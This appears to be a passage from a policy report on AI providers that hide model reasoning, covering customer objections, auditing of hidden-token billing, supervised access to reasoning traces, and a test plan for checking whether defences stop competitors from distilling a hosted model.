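Customers have good grounds to object to hidden reasoning. If an agent deletes a file or abandons a repair, the customer may need to know whether it misread an instruction, followed a malicious one or made a sensible choice on bad information. The actions alone often don't show which. Complete reasoning would give an investigator more to check, although it can also mislead.

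*Fable 5 as an agent*, a customer complaint, objects that the server replaced the model's remarks between commands with summaries, and that the customer couldn't opt out. Only the text that ended the turn was certain to arrive word for word. The customer found the explanation in Amazon's guide and said that Anthropic's own documentation didn't mention it. A provider can at least label which text is the model's own and which is a paraphrase, whatever it decides to hide.

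Hidden output also makes bills hard to check. At $40 per million output tokens, the company pays $1.36 for the billing task's output, including $1.20 for text it never sees. If the provider accidentally overcounted the hidden tokens by 10%, the company would overpay by 12 cents per task and couldn't detect the error from its own records. Customers can't avoid the charge, because AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that the model's reasoning is always on.

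An independent auditor could recount a random sample of hidden tokens without releasing the text. Providers could also let an auditor or a customer's investigator use the provider's machines to read the reasoning behind a serious incident. Showing a few hundred traces a year under supervision would give an imitator very little training data but would answer much of the objection. The provider would need staff and a rule for handling sensitive information in the traces.

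### A test plan before release and after every change

Whether a defence works depends on what a student can learn once it is in place. Anthropic's tests on real transcripts are a good example of how to measure this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful attack as one that uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on high-risk agent tasks. That threshold may be too high for narrow skills, because the AppWorld students improved after training on only 270 trajectories.

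A provider could run the following test:

1. Record exactly what the live service sends to customers through each route, including summaries, notes, token counts and error labels. A fault limited Anthropic's paraphrasing on one route for several days after Fable 5's launch, so testing the intended design isn't enough.
2. Build separate training sets for a direct customer, a buyer of logs and a reader of finished work. Try several sizes, such as 300, 3,000 and 30,000 tasks.
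3. Start with the strongest open model the provider can afford to train, and let it keep its own reasoning. Compare it with an untrained copy and with one trained on a free model's output.
4. Repeat the training with each defence on and off, using the same original responses from the teacher. *DistillGuard* (2026) does this with stored answers to 10,000 prompts, so that random differences in the teacher's work don't distort the comparison.
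5. Give the students RL, then test them on new tasks where the hosted model has a clear lead over open ones. Repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance.
6. Measure what the defence does to honest customers' success rates, costs and ability to find errors.

The provider should decide beforehand how large a gain would make it change the interface or delay the release. It should repeat the test whenever it adds a summary, lengthens progress notes, exposes a new setting or starts selling through another channel. Fine-tuning costs at most about $11,000 in computing by the earlier estimate, so a large provider can afford it for every change. RL is more expensive, and the provider could reserve it for new models and for changes that reveal a new kind of information.
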